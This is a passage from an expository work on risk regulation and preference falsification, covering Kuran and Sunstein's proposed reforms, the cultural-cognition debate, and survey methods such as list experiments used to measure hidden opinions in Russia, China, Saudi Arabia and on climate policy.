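The cost per life saved varies widely among American safety rules. Kuran and Sunstein put it at $100,000 for rules on steering columns and space heaters, and well over $10 million for rules on certain carcinogens. They blame cascades for part of the gap, and they cite an estimate that the government could save 60,000 more lives a year without spending more. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling and the economist Frank Ackerman later objected that most of the environmental measures in the underlying study had never taken effect, so dropping them would free no money, and the number of additional lives that could be saved is probably much smaller.

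Officials can't solve the problem by doing whatever the polls favor. People may feign support in a public meeting or a survey that records their names. An anonymous poll removes the pretense, but respondents may sincerely hold false beliefs they picked up from a cascade. Kuran and Sunstein therefore recommend anonymous polls as one input among several, and they propose "circuit breakers" at different points in a scare.

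| Proposal | Step it is meant to break |
|---|---|
| Lawsuits over knowing falsehoods about products | A campaigner starts a scare with a claim he knows is false |
| A public website on risks | People without information copy their neighbors |
| Anonymous and named surveys, published together | Doubters stay quiet because they think they are alone |
| Outside review of an agency's evidence | An untested claim gains authority when an agency acts on it |
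| A risk committee in Congress | Legislators pass a law while voters are frightened |
| Cost-benefit analysis and a stronger White House review office | Agencies spend money on the danger in the news and neglect larger ones |
| Court review of whether a rule does more good than harm | A badly founded rule takes effect |

The lawsuits are the most troubling idea. By 1999, twelve states let food producers sue people who spread falsehoods about their products, and Texas cattlemen had sued the television host Oprah Winfrey under such a law and lost. Kuran and Sunstein would limit these laws to deliberate lies and might make losing plaintiffs pay the court costs, but they admit that fear of a lawsuit could still silence someone who knows about a real danger. Such a law would have given the retired engineer in the town below the dam a reason to stay quiet.

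The website would give the odds of each danger in terms a high-school student could follow, with more technical detail in deeper layers. When scientists disagreed, it would present both sides. On Love Canal, for example, Lois Gibbs and the scientists who doubted her could each have posted their evidence. Kuran and Sunstein would prefer a private body to run the site, because people would suspect a government site of partisanship.

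The proposed congressional committee would rank dangers against each other and have a say over both laws and budgets. Congress created the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) in 1980, and President Reagan gave it the job of reviewing new regulations in 1981. Kuran and Sunstein want OIRA to set priorities, check alarming studies and make sure that large, neglected dangers get attention. Failing that, they would accept a version of Justice Stephen Breyer's plan for a group of trained risk managers who could move money from small problems to large ones.

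Kuran and Sunstein also consider how their reforms would have affected the three scares they study. After the crash of TWA Flight 800, cost-benefit analysis would have counted the travelers who might drive instead if flying became more expensive. A similar analysis had already helped defeat a proposal to make small children fly in their own safety seats. For Love Canal, they think the committee might have kept the Superfund program smaller. They are less confident about Alar, since growers might have given up the chemical before any official review was finished. The website could not have posted a firm figure in the week of the broadcast either, because the animal study that regulators were waiting for was only half done.

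Slowing the government down also does harm when the danger is real. Suppose officials face ten alarms, acting on each costs $1 billion, and a year's review always separates the true ones from the false. Each true danger kills 500 people during that year. If eight alarms are false, waiting saves $8 billion but 1,000 people die, a saving of $8 million per death. If only two are false, waiting saves $2 billion but 4,000 people die, a saving of $500,000 per death. The case for delay depends on how often alarms are mistaken, which cannot be estimated from three hand-picked scares.

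### What death counts leave out

Kuran and Sunstein do not want experts to have the last word. They accept that voters who know the facts and have thought about the choice may prefer tighter rules for coal-fired power plants over bicycle rules that would save more lives. Much of the reasoning behind this concession came from earlier work by Slovic and his colleagues.

Researchers asked several groups to judge how risky thirty activities and technologies were. Experts' judgments closely followed the number of people each one killed in a year, and the experts ranked nuclear power twentieth. Students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked it first. Yet both groups estimated that nuclear power killed fewer people in an ordinary year than anything else on the list, so they were not simply exaggerating its death toll. Many of them expected far more deaths in a disastrous year, but the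 chance of disaster explained only part of the gap between their risk rankings and their death estimates.

The researchers also had people rate the thirty items on nine qualities, including how much dread they inspired and whether those exposed had chosen the risk. Laypeople and experts gave quite similar ratings, with nuclear power at or near the worst on all the undesirable qualities, but they disagreed about whether those qualities should count when judging how risky it was. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity* reports that in a larger study of some 90 items, people also thought nuclear power's risks were unfairly distributed, while cars, which kill far more people, raised few such concerns.

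A resident below the dam could make the same kind of judgment without miscalculating the risk. Suppose the dam and the local ski slope each kill one person a decade. Skiers choose the slope and enjoy it, but a family below the dam may have had no say in building it and may earn nothing from the summer visitors. Someone who wants more money spent on dam safety than on slope safety is objecting to who bears the risk and who profits.

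There is a strong case that officials should weigh consent and fairness, which a death count omits. The case for weighing dread is weaker, because a cascade can produce it. Kuran and Sunstein point out that people learn from each other which dangers to regard as uncontrollable, so the same hazard can seem manageable in one decade and terrifying in the next. If officials treated dread as a reason to regulate whatever its source, a campaign could frighten people about apples and then cite that fear as grounds for a ban.

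### Worry that follows values

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in the early 1980s that people fear the dangers that fit their idea of how society should work. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, developed this into a theory that surveys could test. His group scores people on two scales. One runs from individualists, who prefer to leave problems to markets and personal choice, to communitarians, who prefer collective solutions. The other runs from people who favor rank and authority to egalitarians. A typical question is whether the government interferes too much in everyday life. In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, Kahan admits that his focus on individual psychology conflicts with an important part of Douglas and Wildavsky's view.

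On this theory, someone who respects hierarchy and free enterprise tends to play down industrial dangers, because regulation would imply that markets and the people in charge had failed. In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) used the theory to attack *Laws of Fear*, in which Sunstein had argued for handing more decisions to insulated experts. They wrote that he had catalogued the mental shortcuts that inflate fear but had ignored culture. They argued that his experts would therefore correct errors of fact but also cut the law off from ordinary people's ideas of a good society.

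The survey evidence is clearest for climate change. Christiansen and Hallsson (2017), in *Democratic Decision Making and the Psychology of Risk*, cite a poll in which 15% of conservative Republicans and 79% of liberal Democrats said that human activity was warming the planet. People who doubt this also tend to think nuclear power is safe and to want less gun control, although the three questions have little to do with each other. Mental shortcuts alone don't explain the pattern, because if one side relied on them more, it should disagree with scientists on every subject, and it doesn't.

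Education does not close the gap either. Kahan, Peters and colleagues, in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, tested about 1,500 Americans on science and arithmetic. Those with the highest scores were the most divided over climate change.

Kahan's group then ran an experiment to find the reason. Participants saw the results of an invented trial of a skin cream. Among patients who used it, 223 improved and 75 got worse, while among those who did not, 107 improved and 21 got worse. Although 223 is the largest number, only 75% of the users improved, compared with 84% of the others, so the cream did harm. Fewer than half the participants worked this out, and people who were good with numbers did better whatever their politics. Other participants saw similar figures presented as crime rates in cities with and without a new gun-control law. Numerate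 liberals now did well if the right answer was that gun control cut crime, and numerate conservatives did well if it was the opposite. Skill with numbers helped very little when the right answer was unwelcome. The experiment shows how people read evidence on a subject they already argue about, so it can't show how they came to be worried.

Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replied that culture is not a rival explanation. He traced cultural differences mainly to two familiar weaknesses: people are swayed by what those around them seem to think, and their moral commitments influence their judgments of fact. A fear shared by a whole group can therefore still be mistaken. Officials must not neglect people's values, he wrote, but "it is hardly undemocratic for them to ignore people's errors of fact." Kahan quotes the line in the Cultural Cognition Project's ten-year retrospective, *Is cultural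 cognition an instance of "bounded rationality"?*, and acknowledges that Sunstein's reading had become orthodox among decision scientists.

Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that a commitment to democracy forbids dismissing popular fears so easily. Kahan defended fear itself in a later article, *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*. He argued that fear can be how people perceive a threat to something they value, just as grief is the fitting response to the death of someone they valued. But in *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005), he suggested that the best defense of Sunstein's program might be that the dry language of costs and benefits lets a government decide without endorsing one side's vision of society.

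Neither side's principle is easy to apply. Suppose a woman wants to ban a pesticide that gives each person a one-in-a-million chance of dying each year. She may think the risk is a thousand times larger, or she may know the figure and resent a company's imposing any risk on her. As Christiansen and Hallsson point out, officials can't tell which from her demand alone. They suggest that officials should aim for what people would want if they had the facts right, but admit that this is hard to discover. Sunstein infers it from what people will pay for safety or how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. But the same biases can affect those choices, and analysts usually throw out survey answers from people who refuse to put a price on safety. Christiansen and Hallsson also reject Kahan's suggestion that beliefs about risk deserve much the same respect as values. They are right to, because a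 false belief about whether a vaccine causes a disease is still false when it fits someone's outlook.

### Contagion and culture compared

The two accounts make different predictions, at least in their simple forms.

| | If worry spreads by contagion | If worry follows values |
|---|---|---|
| Who becomes worried | People who hear alarm from others they trust | People whose view of society the danger seems to confirm |
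| How fast | Within weeks or months, and it can reverse | Slowly, unless the danger takes on a political meaning |
| Political split | Only if the two sides listen to different people | Yes, with the same people lining up on unrelated dangers |
| Effect of knowing more science | Brings people closer to the experts | Drives the two sides further apart |

Contagion explains how quickly public fears spread better than values do. Kuran and Sunstein note that Americans came to fear ozone depletion within a few years, and waste dumps within a few months of Love Canal. People's basic values do not change that quickly. Values alone also cannot explain why a danger becomes divisive when it does. Christiansen and Hallsson report that climate change was not especially divisive in the early 1990s, and that the HPV vaccine became divisive only after blunders by its manufacturer. They say the question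 of how dangers become divisive is largely unanswered.

Many fears never divide people along political lines. When Kuran and Sunstein were writing, Europeans strongly opposed genetically modified food, while Americans seemed unconcerned, perhaps because few knew they were eating it. By 2015, only 37% of American adults thought such food was safe, compared with 88% of the scientists in the same report. Yet American opinion did not divide along cultural lines. The same was true of artificial sweeteners, cell-phone radiation and, at that time, the measles vaccine. On all these issues, people who knew more science were more likely to agree with scientists, whatever their outlook.

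The clusters of opinion on climate, guns and nuclear power favor the cultural account, but contagion can also produce clusters. Kuran and Sunstein observe that a cascade can spread through one group but not another, because people discount sources they distrust. If most people's friends share their politics, each political group will develop its own fears. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to study people who are judging a new danger without hearing other people's opinions. Kahan's group came close to this in 2009, when it surveyed more than 1,800 Americans about nanotechnology, which most of them knew little about. Cultural outlook made little difference among those who received no information. Those who read the same balanced account of risks and benefits divided along cultural lines, although they had no one else's opinion to copy and no social pressure to conform.

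A cascade can frighten people without dividing them by their values, and such divisions can also arise without a cascade. The spread of concern from person to person probably largely determines when people start talking about a danger, while their values probably determine who takes it up once it has become a sign of belonging to one side. Christiansen and Hallsson treat cultural conflict as an important class of exceptions to the usual errors, but they add that these exceptions are common among the dangers on which the public and experts disagree.

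An outside review or a cooling-off period does little harm if a dispute turns out to be about values. The website would probably calm a scare over sweeteners, but on climate or guns the most numerate readers might just search it for evidence for their own side. Giving insulated officials the final decision is the riskiest reform, because in disputes over values they would be overruling what half the country wants as well as what it believes.

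### When officials share the error

Officials who are insulated from the public can still start a cascade among themselves, since members of a small office read the same reports, defer to the same senior colleagues and depend on one another for promotion. Experts' outlooks and employers may also influence their judgment. When Slovic and others surveyed toxicologists in the early 1990s, those working in industry considered chemicals safer than those at universities did. A critical reviewer of Sunstein's book *Risk and Reason* argued that Sunstein therefore had to show that the cost-benefit experts were right as well as that the public was wrong.

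British officials resisted public alarm about mad cow disease, as the reforms are meant to help officials do, and they were wrong. In 1989 a scientific working party judged the risk to people to be remote, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if it was wrong. For years, ministers and civil servants repeated the judgment and overlooked the warning. In 1990 the agriculture minister offered his small daughter a hamburger on camera. In 1996 the government announced that the disease had probably passed to humans, and it has since killed 178 people in Britain. A public inquiry under Lord Phillips concluded in 2000 that officials had not lied, but had sincerely believed the risk was remote and had been preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. Each reassurance seemed to add to the evidence, but most of them rested on the same provisional judgment from 1989.

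Kuran and Sunstein see part of this problem. They acknowledge that judges are susceptible to cascades, and they warn in a footnote that scientists reviewing a popular claim may hesitate to question it if their names will become public. They recommend keeping reviewers anonymous, but add that this won't remove bias and that experts can be more overconfident than laypeople who know how little they know. Several of their other proposals would help against a shared silence. They want OIRA to repeat important studies and to compare American policy with other countries' policies to find American mistakes. In the British case, such a comparison would have shown that the United States had banned imports of British cattle in 1989, although officials might have attributed that to caution or trade policy.

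The surveys on the website could also help if they covered the agencies' own scientists. If an anonymous poll found that a third of an agency's toxicologists doubted its official position, the doubters would learn that others shared their doubts, and everyone else would learn that the matter was less settled than it looked. Kuran and Sunstein propose such surveys for public controversies in general, but they do not discuss using them inside an agency or propose any protection for employees who dissent under their own names.

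Another weakness of the review office is that it sits in the White House and the president can dismiss its head at will. Sunstein ran it from 2009 to 2012. In September 2011 he followed President Obama's instructions to send back a stricter ozone limit that the EPA had proposed. Obama cited the burden on a weak economy. The decision may have been reasonable, but an office that must follow such instructions can resist public alarm only while the president wants it to.

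## How researchers measure opinions that people hide

Kuran and Sunstein's plan to publish anonymous and named surveys side by side works only if people answer anonymous surveys truthfully. Some respondents do not believe a promise of anonymity, so researchers have developed indirect questions, which protect respondents better but give much less precise estimates. Other researchers ask people what they think everyone else believes, or study private letters and messages that later become public.

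### Answers in private and in public

The simplest method is to ask two randomly chosen groups the same question, promising one group secrecy and telling the other that people from their area may see the answers. If the groups are large, any sizable difference in their answers comes from what they were told about privacy.

Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, measured hidden opinions by observing a real choice instead of asking people what they thought. In 2018 they offered each of 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area a small cash bonus for authorizing a donation to a strongly anti-immigration organization. They told half that their choice would stay anonymous, and used wording that led the other half to expect that local participants would be able to see who had donated. They also varied what people believed about their neighbors by truthfully telling some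 that Hillary Clinton had won Pittsburgh's county in 2016 and others that Donald Trump had won the wider metropolitan area.

| | Donated when anonymous | Donated when others might see |
|---|---|---|
| Told that Clinton won locally | 30% | 20% |
| Told that Trump won locally | 31% | 33% |

In the Clinton group, about a third of those willing to donate in private would not do so in public. The news about Trump closed that gap but did not change private donations, so it made people who were already hostile to immigrants more willing to show it without making anyone more hostile. Participants who heard that Trump had won guessed that 50% of local voters shared an anti-immigrant view, compared with 43% in the Clinton group. This fairly small change in what people thought their neighbors believed was enough to bring a hidden view into the open, as Kuran's threshold model would predict.

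The researchers then asked about 1,800 Democrats to split two dollars with one of the donors. The Democrats gave significantly more to people who had donated publicly where Trump won than to the other donors, presumably because those people might only have been going along with their neighbors. When a view seems popular, hearing someone express it reveals less about what that person believes.

*How Mainstream Politicians Erode Norms* (Valentim, Dinas and Ziblatt, 2025) reports experiments in which anti-immigrant statements from mainstream politicians weakened norms of tolerance more than similar statements from the radical right.

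A weakness of this method is that somebody still receives the "private" answers. In Pittsburgh, the survey company knew who the participants were, although the researchers did not. Exposed donors also risked only a stranger's low opinion, so the ten-point gap is a poor guide to how much people hide when they could lose a job.

### Hiding one answer among others

In a *list experiment*, nobody has to answer the sensitive question on its own. Suppose researchers want to know how many of 1,000 adults in the silent town below the dam are worried. They randomly split the adults into two groups. One group sees three dull statements: "I swam in the lake this year," "I own a boat," and "I read the local paper." The other group sees the same three plus a fourth, "The dam worries me." Everyone reports how many statements are true of them, but not which ones.

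Suppose the first group averages 1.30 and the second 1.88. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the second group should also average about 1.30 on the three dull statements. The extra 0.58 must come from the fourth, so about 58% are worried. If only 12% admit to worry when an interviewer asks directly, about 46% of the town is hiding it. The waitress's answer of "two" doesn't reveal whether she is worried. Researchers try to choose dull statements that few people would accept all three of, because anyone who answers "four" reveals their worry.

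*Randomized response*, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, uses chance to hide each person's answer. In a common version, each person flips a coin where the interviewer can't see it, says "yes" on heads whatever the truth, and answers honestly on tails. If 58% of a town is worried about a risk, 100 people will give about 50 automatic yeses and 29 honest ones. The researcher sees only the total of 79, subtracts the expected 50, and doubles the remaining 29 to estimate that 58% are worried.

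Some people break the rules because they dislike saying "yes" to something that isn't true, and even a few of them can distort the estimate. If 5 of the 50 people who flipped heads say "no" anyway, the total falls from 79 to 74 and the estimate from 58% to 48%. The method also protects people only partly. When everyone follows the rules, 58 of the 79 people who say "yes" really are worried, so a suspicious hotel manager would have reason to wonder about all of them.

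Researchers can seldom check these methods because they usually don't know the true figure. Bryn Rosenfeld, Kosuke Imai and Jacob Shapiro tested them against an official vote count in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions* (2016). Mississippi voters had rejected an anti-abortion measure in 2011. When the researchers asked people directly how they had voted, the share who admitted voting against it was far below the official figure. The indirect methods came much closer, and randomized response came closer than the list method.

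### How popular is Vladimir Putin?

The best-known use of the list experiment is *Is Putin's popularity real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017), which tested whether Russians were lying when they told pollsters that they approved of their president. In January 2015, some respondents said how many of three Russian politicians they supported, and others did the same for a list that also included Putin. The averages were 1.11 and 1.92, and the difference of 0.81 puts his support at 81%. When interviewers asked directly, 86% said they supported him. The five-point gap was well within the margin of error, so the researchers concluded that his popularity was largely real.

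Starting in late 2020, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues ran the surveys again, and reported the results in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (2023). By then Putin's ratings had dropped, the opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned, and the state was arresting protesters. When asked directly, 63% to 69% of respondents backed Putin, while the list experiments put his support at 40% to 54%. In June 2022, four months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, direct questions showed 84% support and the list experiment showed 63%. Taken at face value, that gap means about a fifth of Russians were hiding their opposition.

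Frye and colleagues also ran their list experiment on politicians whom Russians have little reason to lie about, including Fidel Castro. If a list makes Castro look less popular than direct questions do, the cause is the list itself, perhaps because people count carelessly as it gets longer. The researchers call this artificial deflation. Castro did look less popular, which cast serious doubt on the experiment's evidence that people were hiding their opinions.

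| June 2022 | Direct question | List experiment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, among historical leaders | 84% | 63% | 21 points |
| Castro, among foreign leaders | 54% | 40% | 14 points |
| Putin, among everyday statements | 84% | 55% | 29 points |
| Castro, among everyday statements | 54% | 23% | 31 points |

Subtracting Castro's gap from Putin's leaves seven points in one version and a negative number in the other. Each list estimate has a margin of error of nine or ten points, compared with about two for a direct question to the same sample. The data are therefore consistent both with nobody hiding opposition and with a tenth of people hiding it. The researchers think it more plausible that Putin was about as popular as the polls suggested. They admit that without the Castro lists they might have made strong claims that were wrong.

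Backing Navalny in early 2021 was plainly risky, yet list experiments estimated his support at 15% to 23%, close to the 20% to 22% who backed him when asked directly. If respondents undercounted him as they did Castro, his true support was higher than either figure.

No questioning technique can remove the difficulty that sincere opinions may depend on what people think others believe. *Endogenous Popularity* describes four Russian surveys in which researchers changed respondents' beliefs about Putin's popularity. It reports that this changed how much they supported him, and that list experiments suggested the change was sincere. Some of his supporters may back him because they think everyone does, and their support could collapse if they learn otherwise, even though none of them has lied to a pollster.

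### A purge in the middle of a survey

Under many governments, researchers can't ask sensitive questions at all. Jiang and Yang (2016), in *Lying or Believing?*, got around this by using a national survey that happened to be under way when Chinese television announced, on September 25, 2006, that the Communist Party had dismissed its Shanghai chief, Chen Liangyu, for corruption. Chen was popular in the city, and much of the foreign press saw the affair as a power struggle. Interviewers questioned 119 people in Shanghai before the news and 281 afterwards.

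Jiang and Yang compared answers to two kinds of question. Three were close to loyalty tests, such as whether following the government can ever be wrong. Three others looked harmless: how happy people were, whether courts always side with the government in major cases, and which group had gained most in the past ten years. Someone who believed the official story, that the government had just caught a criminal, should have answered both sets more favorably.

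Instead, compared with answers in other Chinese provinces, professed loyalty rose by up to a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers usually vary), while happiness fell by half a standard deviation and belief that courts were independent fell by about 0.4. People did not become noticeably more likely to say that officials had gained most, a change one would expect if the scandal had taught them something about corruption.

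Three findings together make it likely that some people were pretending to be loyal, although the unhappiness alone could reflect grief at losing a good administrator. Happiness had not dropped at the same point in the previous year's survey. After the purge, but not before it, people professed more loyalty to older interviewers, whom they could more easily mistake for officials. Those who gave the gloomiest answers also tended to profess more loyalty than their circumstances would predict, though this link was weak. The method can't show how many people were pretending, because it measures a shift in average answers, not the share of people who hide something. A happiness question is also a very indirect way to learn what somebody thinks of a party purge.

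The gap was widest among the rich, people with a college education, daily internet users and state employees. Employees of private firms became just as disenchanted but did not profess more loyalty, presumably because the state had less hold over them. People in their fifties, who had grown up during the Cultural Revolution, also showed a wide gap. If this holds elsewhere, the people who know most about a risk may also have the most to lose by talking about it, so their apparent calm is not good evidence that the risk is small.

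### Guessing what the neighbors think

Researchers can also ask people for their own opinion and for their guess about what others think, then compare the guesses with the opinions people actually reported. This shows how far people misjudge others' opinions, but not whether they misstate their own.

For *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and gathered them in sessions of 30. The men in each session came from the same area and, on average, knew half of the others in the room. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then paid the men for accurately guessing how many others in their session had agreed. About three-quarters guessed too low.

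Next, half of the men learned the true number for their session. All the men then chose between an online gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. Of the informed men, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. The whole increase came from men who had guessed too low. When the researchers telephoned three to five months later, 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home and 6% had been to an interview, compared with 6% and 1% of the other wives. The sample was too small to show whether more of the informed men's wives were working.

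In a second experiment, which did not involve husbands, a Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a day's work, either telephoning from home or interviewing people in malls for 20% more pay. Some were first told that 82% of young married men in a national survey approved of women working outside the home. Hearing this raised the share who chose the malls from 18% to 33%.

The men might have been claiming liberal views to please the researchers. Bursztyn and colleagues tested this with a list experiment in their national survey of about 1,500 men. It gave 80% approval, almost the same as the direct question, so here an anonymous survey was enough. (The list may have undercounted, as it did in Russia, but that would only strengthen the conclusion.)

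This study fits the idea of pluralistic ignorance less well than its status as a standard example suggests. In the Riyadh sessions the average guess was only about seven points too low. A typical man thought that around 80% of the others agreed with him, so he knew he was in the majority but underestimated its size. The errors were larger in the national survey, where people were guessing about strangers and 92% guessed too low. It is a little surprising that correcting a seven-point error had such a large effect. Perhaps some men also took the announcement as a sign that respectable people now discuss the subject. In another of the surveys, most Saudi men said they rarely discussed it, and those men made by far the largest errors.

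The wording of the question matters too. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* describes a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh that largely reproduced the underestimate, but the pattern was markedly different on questions about how women's work affects the family.

### Support for climate action

The same method has found what look like very large hidden majorities on climate change, the subject closest to risk that anyone has studied this way. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, asked 6,119 Americans in spring 2021 to estimate what share of the country was worried about climate change and what share supported each of four policies. They compared the estimates with national polls from the same year that described the policies in the same words.

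| | Share in polls | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat worried about climate change | 66% | 43% |
| Tax on fossil fuel companies, with other taxes cut to match | 67% | 37% |
| Wind and solar power on public land | 80% | 43% |
| All electricity from renewable sources by 2035 | 66% | 40% |
| Green New Deal | 66% | 38% |

Between 79% and 88% of people guessed too low on each item. Residents of every state guessed too low, as did Democrats, Republicans and independents. People with doctorates were off by 27 points on average, and people who had not finished high school by 28. Guesses were slightly better in states with more climate protests, which may reflect the availability heuristic, but the states with the most and fewest protests differed by only about two points.

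In *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* (2024), Andre, Boneva and colleagues used interviews with nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Of these, 69% said they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change. Our World in Data reports that, on average, people guessed 43% of their fellow citizens would do the same, and the guesses were too low in every country.

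One reason to treat these gaps with some caution is that people are bad at estimating percentages of any kind. They overestimate the size of small groups and underestimate the size of large ones. *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to general habits of thought. Weisberg's *Muslims, Gays, and Vowels* describes earlier research in which a general model of how people judge proportions explained such errors without assuming fear or prejudice. A 2025 YouGov experiment with 3,906 Americans also found that people overestimate the size of small groups.

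A habit of hedging guesses toward the middle could explain part of the climate results but not all of them. If people guessed halfway between the truth and 50%, they would put a true figure of 80% at 65% and one of 66% at 58%, both still majorities. To guess 43% when the true figure is 66%, they would have to hedge halfway toward 20% instead. That would mean they already believed climate worry was rare, and hedging doesn't explain that belief.

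The "true" figure in the worldwide survey may be too high. Interviewers asked people by telephone or face to face whether they would give up 1% of their income, and it is easy to tell a stranger yes. If some people overstated their willingness, the guess that 43% would do so was more accurate than it appears.

Poll questions also leave out a policy's opponents and its costs. In 2016 Washington, a fairly liberal state, held a referendum on a carbon tax with matching cuts in other taxes, much like the tax in the polls. About 41% voted for it by secret ballot. A different carbon fee got about 43% in 2018. Oil companies spent heavily against the second measure, and some environmental groups disliked the first, so these votes don't measure opinion alone either. Still, the results were closer to the 37% support that Americans guessed than to the 67% in the polls. Some of the hidden majority may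 like the idea of a carbon tax but not vote for one.

None of these polls bears on how dangerous warming is, which scientists judge from measurements.

### Five scientists and the origin of Covid

Private records that come out later are especially useful because the writers, such as the asbestos executives who agreed in 1935 to keep quiet, were not answering a researcher. But someone, often an opponent in a lawsuit or a legislature, chooses which records to release. People talking to colleagues also exaggerate, joke, and try out ideas they soon drop.

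In March 2020 the biologist Kristian Andersen and four co-authors published *The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2* in *Nature Medicine*. They wrote that they did not believe any laboratory origin was plausible for the virus that causes Covid. Journalists and officials repeatedly cited the paper as proof that a laboratory origin was a conspiracy theory. Emails released in 2021, and private messages released through a House of Representatives investigation in 2023, showed that the same scientists had taken the idea very seriously weeks earlier.

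On January 31 Andersen had written to Anthony Fauci, the American government's leading infectious disease official, that some features of the virus potentially looked engineered, but that his opinion might change with more analysis. In early February he told his co-authors that an escape from a laboratory was very likely, because scientists in Wuhan were already doing that sort of work. Another author, Andrew Rambaut, worried about the uproar if anyone serious accused China of even an accidental release. He suggested that they be content to attribute the virus to nature, since they couldn't distinguish an escape from natural evolution. Andersen agreed that this was reasonable, though he complained about politics getting into science.

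On one reading, this is knowledge falsification with a written motive. The timing of later messages supports that reading. Andersen and his co-author Robert Garry told Congress in 2023 that new evidence had changed their minds. Andersen gave particular weight to related viruses in pangolins, which turned out to share a feature he had found suspicious. Yet on February 20, 2020, when the pangolin data were already out, he wrote to an editor at *Nature* that none of this helped to refute a laboratory origin, and that such an origin deserved serious consideration. In April, a month after publication, he told his co-authors that he still wasn't fully convinced that no laboratory culture had been involved.

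The messages can also be read as showing scientists doing their job. They had a suspicion, told the authorities at once, spent weeks trying to disprove it, and found that some of the strange features occurred in nature. The pangolin viruses did remove one reason for suspecting engineering. Andersen's doubts in April were about routine growth of the virus in a laboratory, a weaker claim than the deliberate design he had first feared. People can also keep worrying about something they think is unlikely.

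Both readings are partly right. The change between January and March looks genuine, since the private messages also become less alarmed. But the authors' private position in the spring was something like "probably not, though we can't rule it out", and what they published was much firmer. They misstated their certainty more than their conclusion. In Kuran and Sunstein's terms, this is one of the milder forms of falsification, but it still had a large effect because thousands of people who couldn't check the claim took its firmness as information.

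Scientists in general seem to have settled near that private position. For a 2024 report, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute surveyed 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other specialists, who on average put the chance of a natural origin at about 77% and of a research accident at about 21%. As a group they took the possibility of an accident seriously, but the survey revealed no hidden majority who favored a laboratory origin. Even if the messages had been damning throughout, they could not have settled where the virus came from, because none of the five men knew in February 2020.

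### How large the hidden share usually is

Outright pretense is less common, in most places where researchers have measured it, than stories about revolutions suggest. Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor pooled three decades of list experiments in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (2020) and found that direct questions were typically off by less than ten percentage points. The error is probably smaller still for ordinary subjects, because researchers mostly run these experiments where they expect people to lie. The ten-point gap in Pittsburgh is about as large as one should expect in a free country.

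A ten-point gap between stated and private opinion can hide a majority only when the true figure is between 50% and 60%. Hidden majorities of the kind Kuran described are therefore rare in this research, and the large ones come almost entirely from studies of what people guess about each other. Police states may be different, but the methods are also least reliable there, as with the estimates of Putin's support. None of these studies surveyed a town during a scare, when the pressure to sound worried is greatest. The climate findings come closest, but they concern people underestimating how much others worry rather than faking worry themselves.

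People who believe they are outnumbered are slightly less willing to speak up. *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (Matthes and colleagues, 2018) combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10 between how much support people saw for their opinion and how willing they were to voice it. If half of all people speak up, that means roughly 55% of those who feel supported do so, compared with 45% of those who don't. The link was no weaker online. It was strongest, at 0.34, when people talked with family, friends or neighbors about issues that touched their own lives, which on the same rough scale means 67% against 33%. Matthes and colleagues consider the overall effect stronger than earlier researchers had thought, but it still gives only weak support to Noelle-Neumann's spiral of silence. The higher figure is more relevant to a local risk, such as a town's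 worry about its dam.

Telling people what others really think has worked in some cases and failed in others. In *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025) questioned 3,653 people in 11 countries, who underestimated how many of their fellow citizens accept that humans cause climate change. The error ranged from at least 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia to 20.8 in Brazil. Telling some of them the real figures had almost no effect on their willingness to change how they lived or their support for government action. It may have made them very slightly more willing to state their opinion, but the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Geiger and colleagues point out that many earlier experiments with better results had given people invented figures, which can be more favorable than the real ones.

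The Saudi men and the Pittsburgh donors already wanted to act, each could do so alone, and the main obstacle was their neighbors' disapproval. The climate respondents differed because people deciding whether to fly less or vote for a carbon tax worry mostly about the cost, and learning what their neighbors think doesn't lower it. The Hong Kong students who stayed home from a march after learning that others would go also weren't held back by disapproval.

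By that reasoning, an anonymous survey would make a big difference to the waitress below the dam, who hides her worry only because of her manager and neighbors. If the newspaper reported that 60 of every 100 adults in town were privately worried, she would probably speak up. The other 40 would learn that they were in the minority, and some of them might start to hide their own opinion of the dam.

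## What public alarm or silence is evidence of

Most people never see an anonymous survey about a danger, so they have to decide how worried to be based on public warnings or silence. To do this well, they need to estimate how many people are privately worried and how reliable that worry is as evidence of the danger.

### From voices to worry

A simple formula connects what people say with what they think:

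share speaking = w·s + (1 − w)·f

Here w is the share of people who are privately worried, s is the chance that a worried person sounds alarmed in public, and f is the chance that an unworried person does. In the alarmed town below the dam, w was 45%, s was 100% and f was about 55%, so 75% of people sounded alarmed. In the silent town, w was 60%, s was 5% and f was zero, so 3% did.

A listener hears only the total, and many combinations of w, s and f can produce the same total. Suppose 10,000 experts work on a technology. One year 20 of them warn that it could cause a disaster, and five years later 1,000 do. The table gives three histories that fit these numbers exactly.

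| What happened | Privately worried (w) | Worried experts who speak (s) | Unworried experts who join in (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
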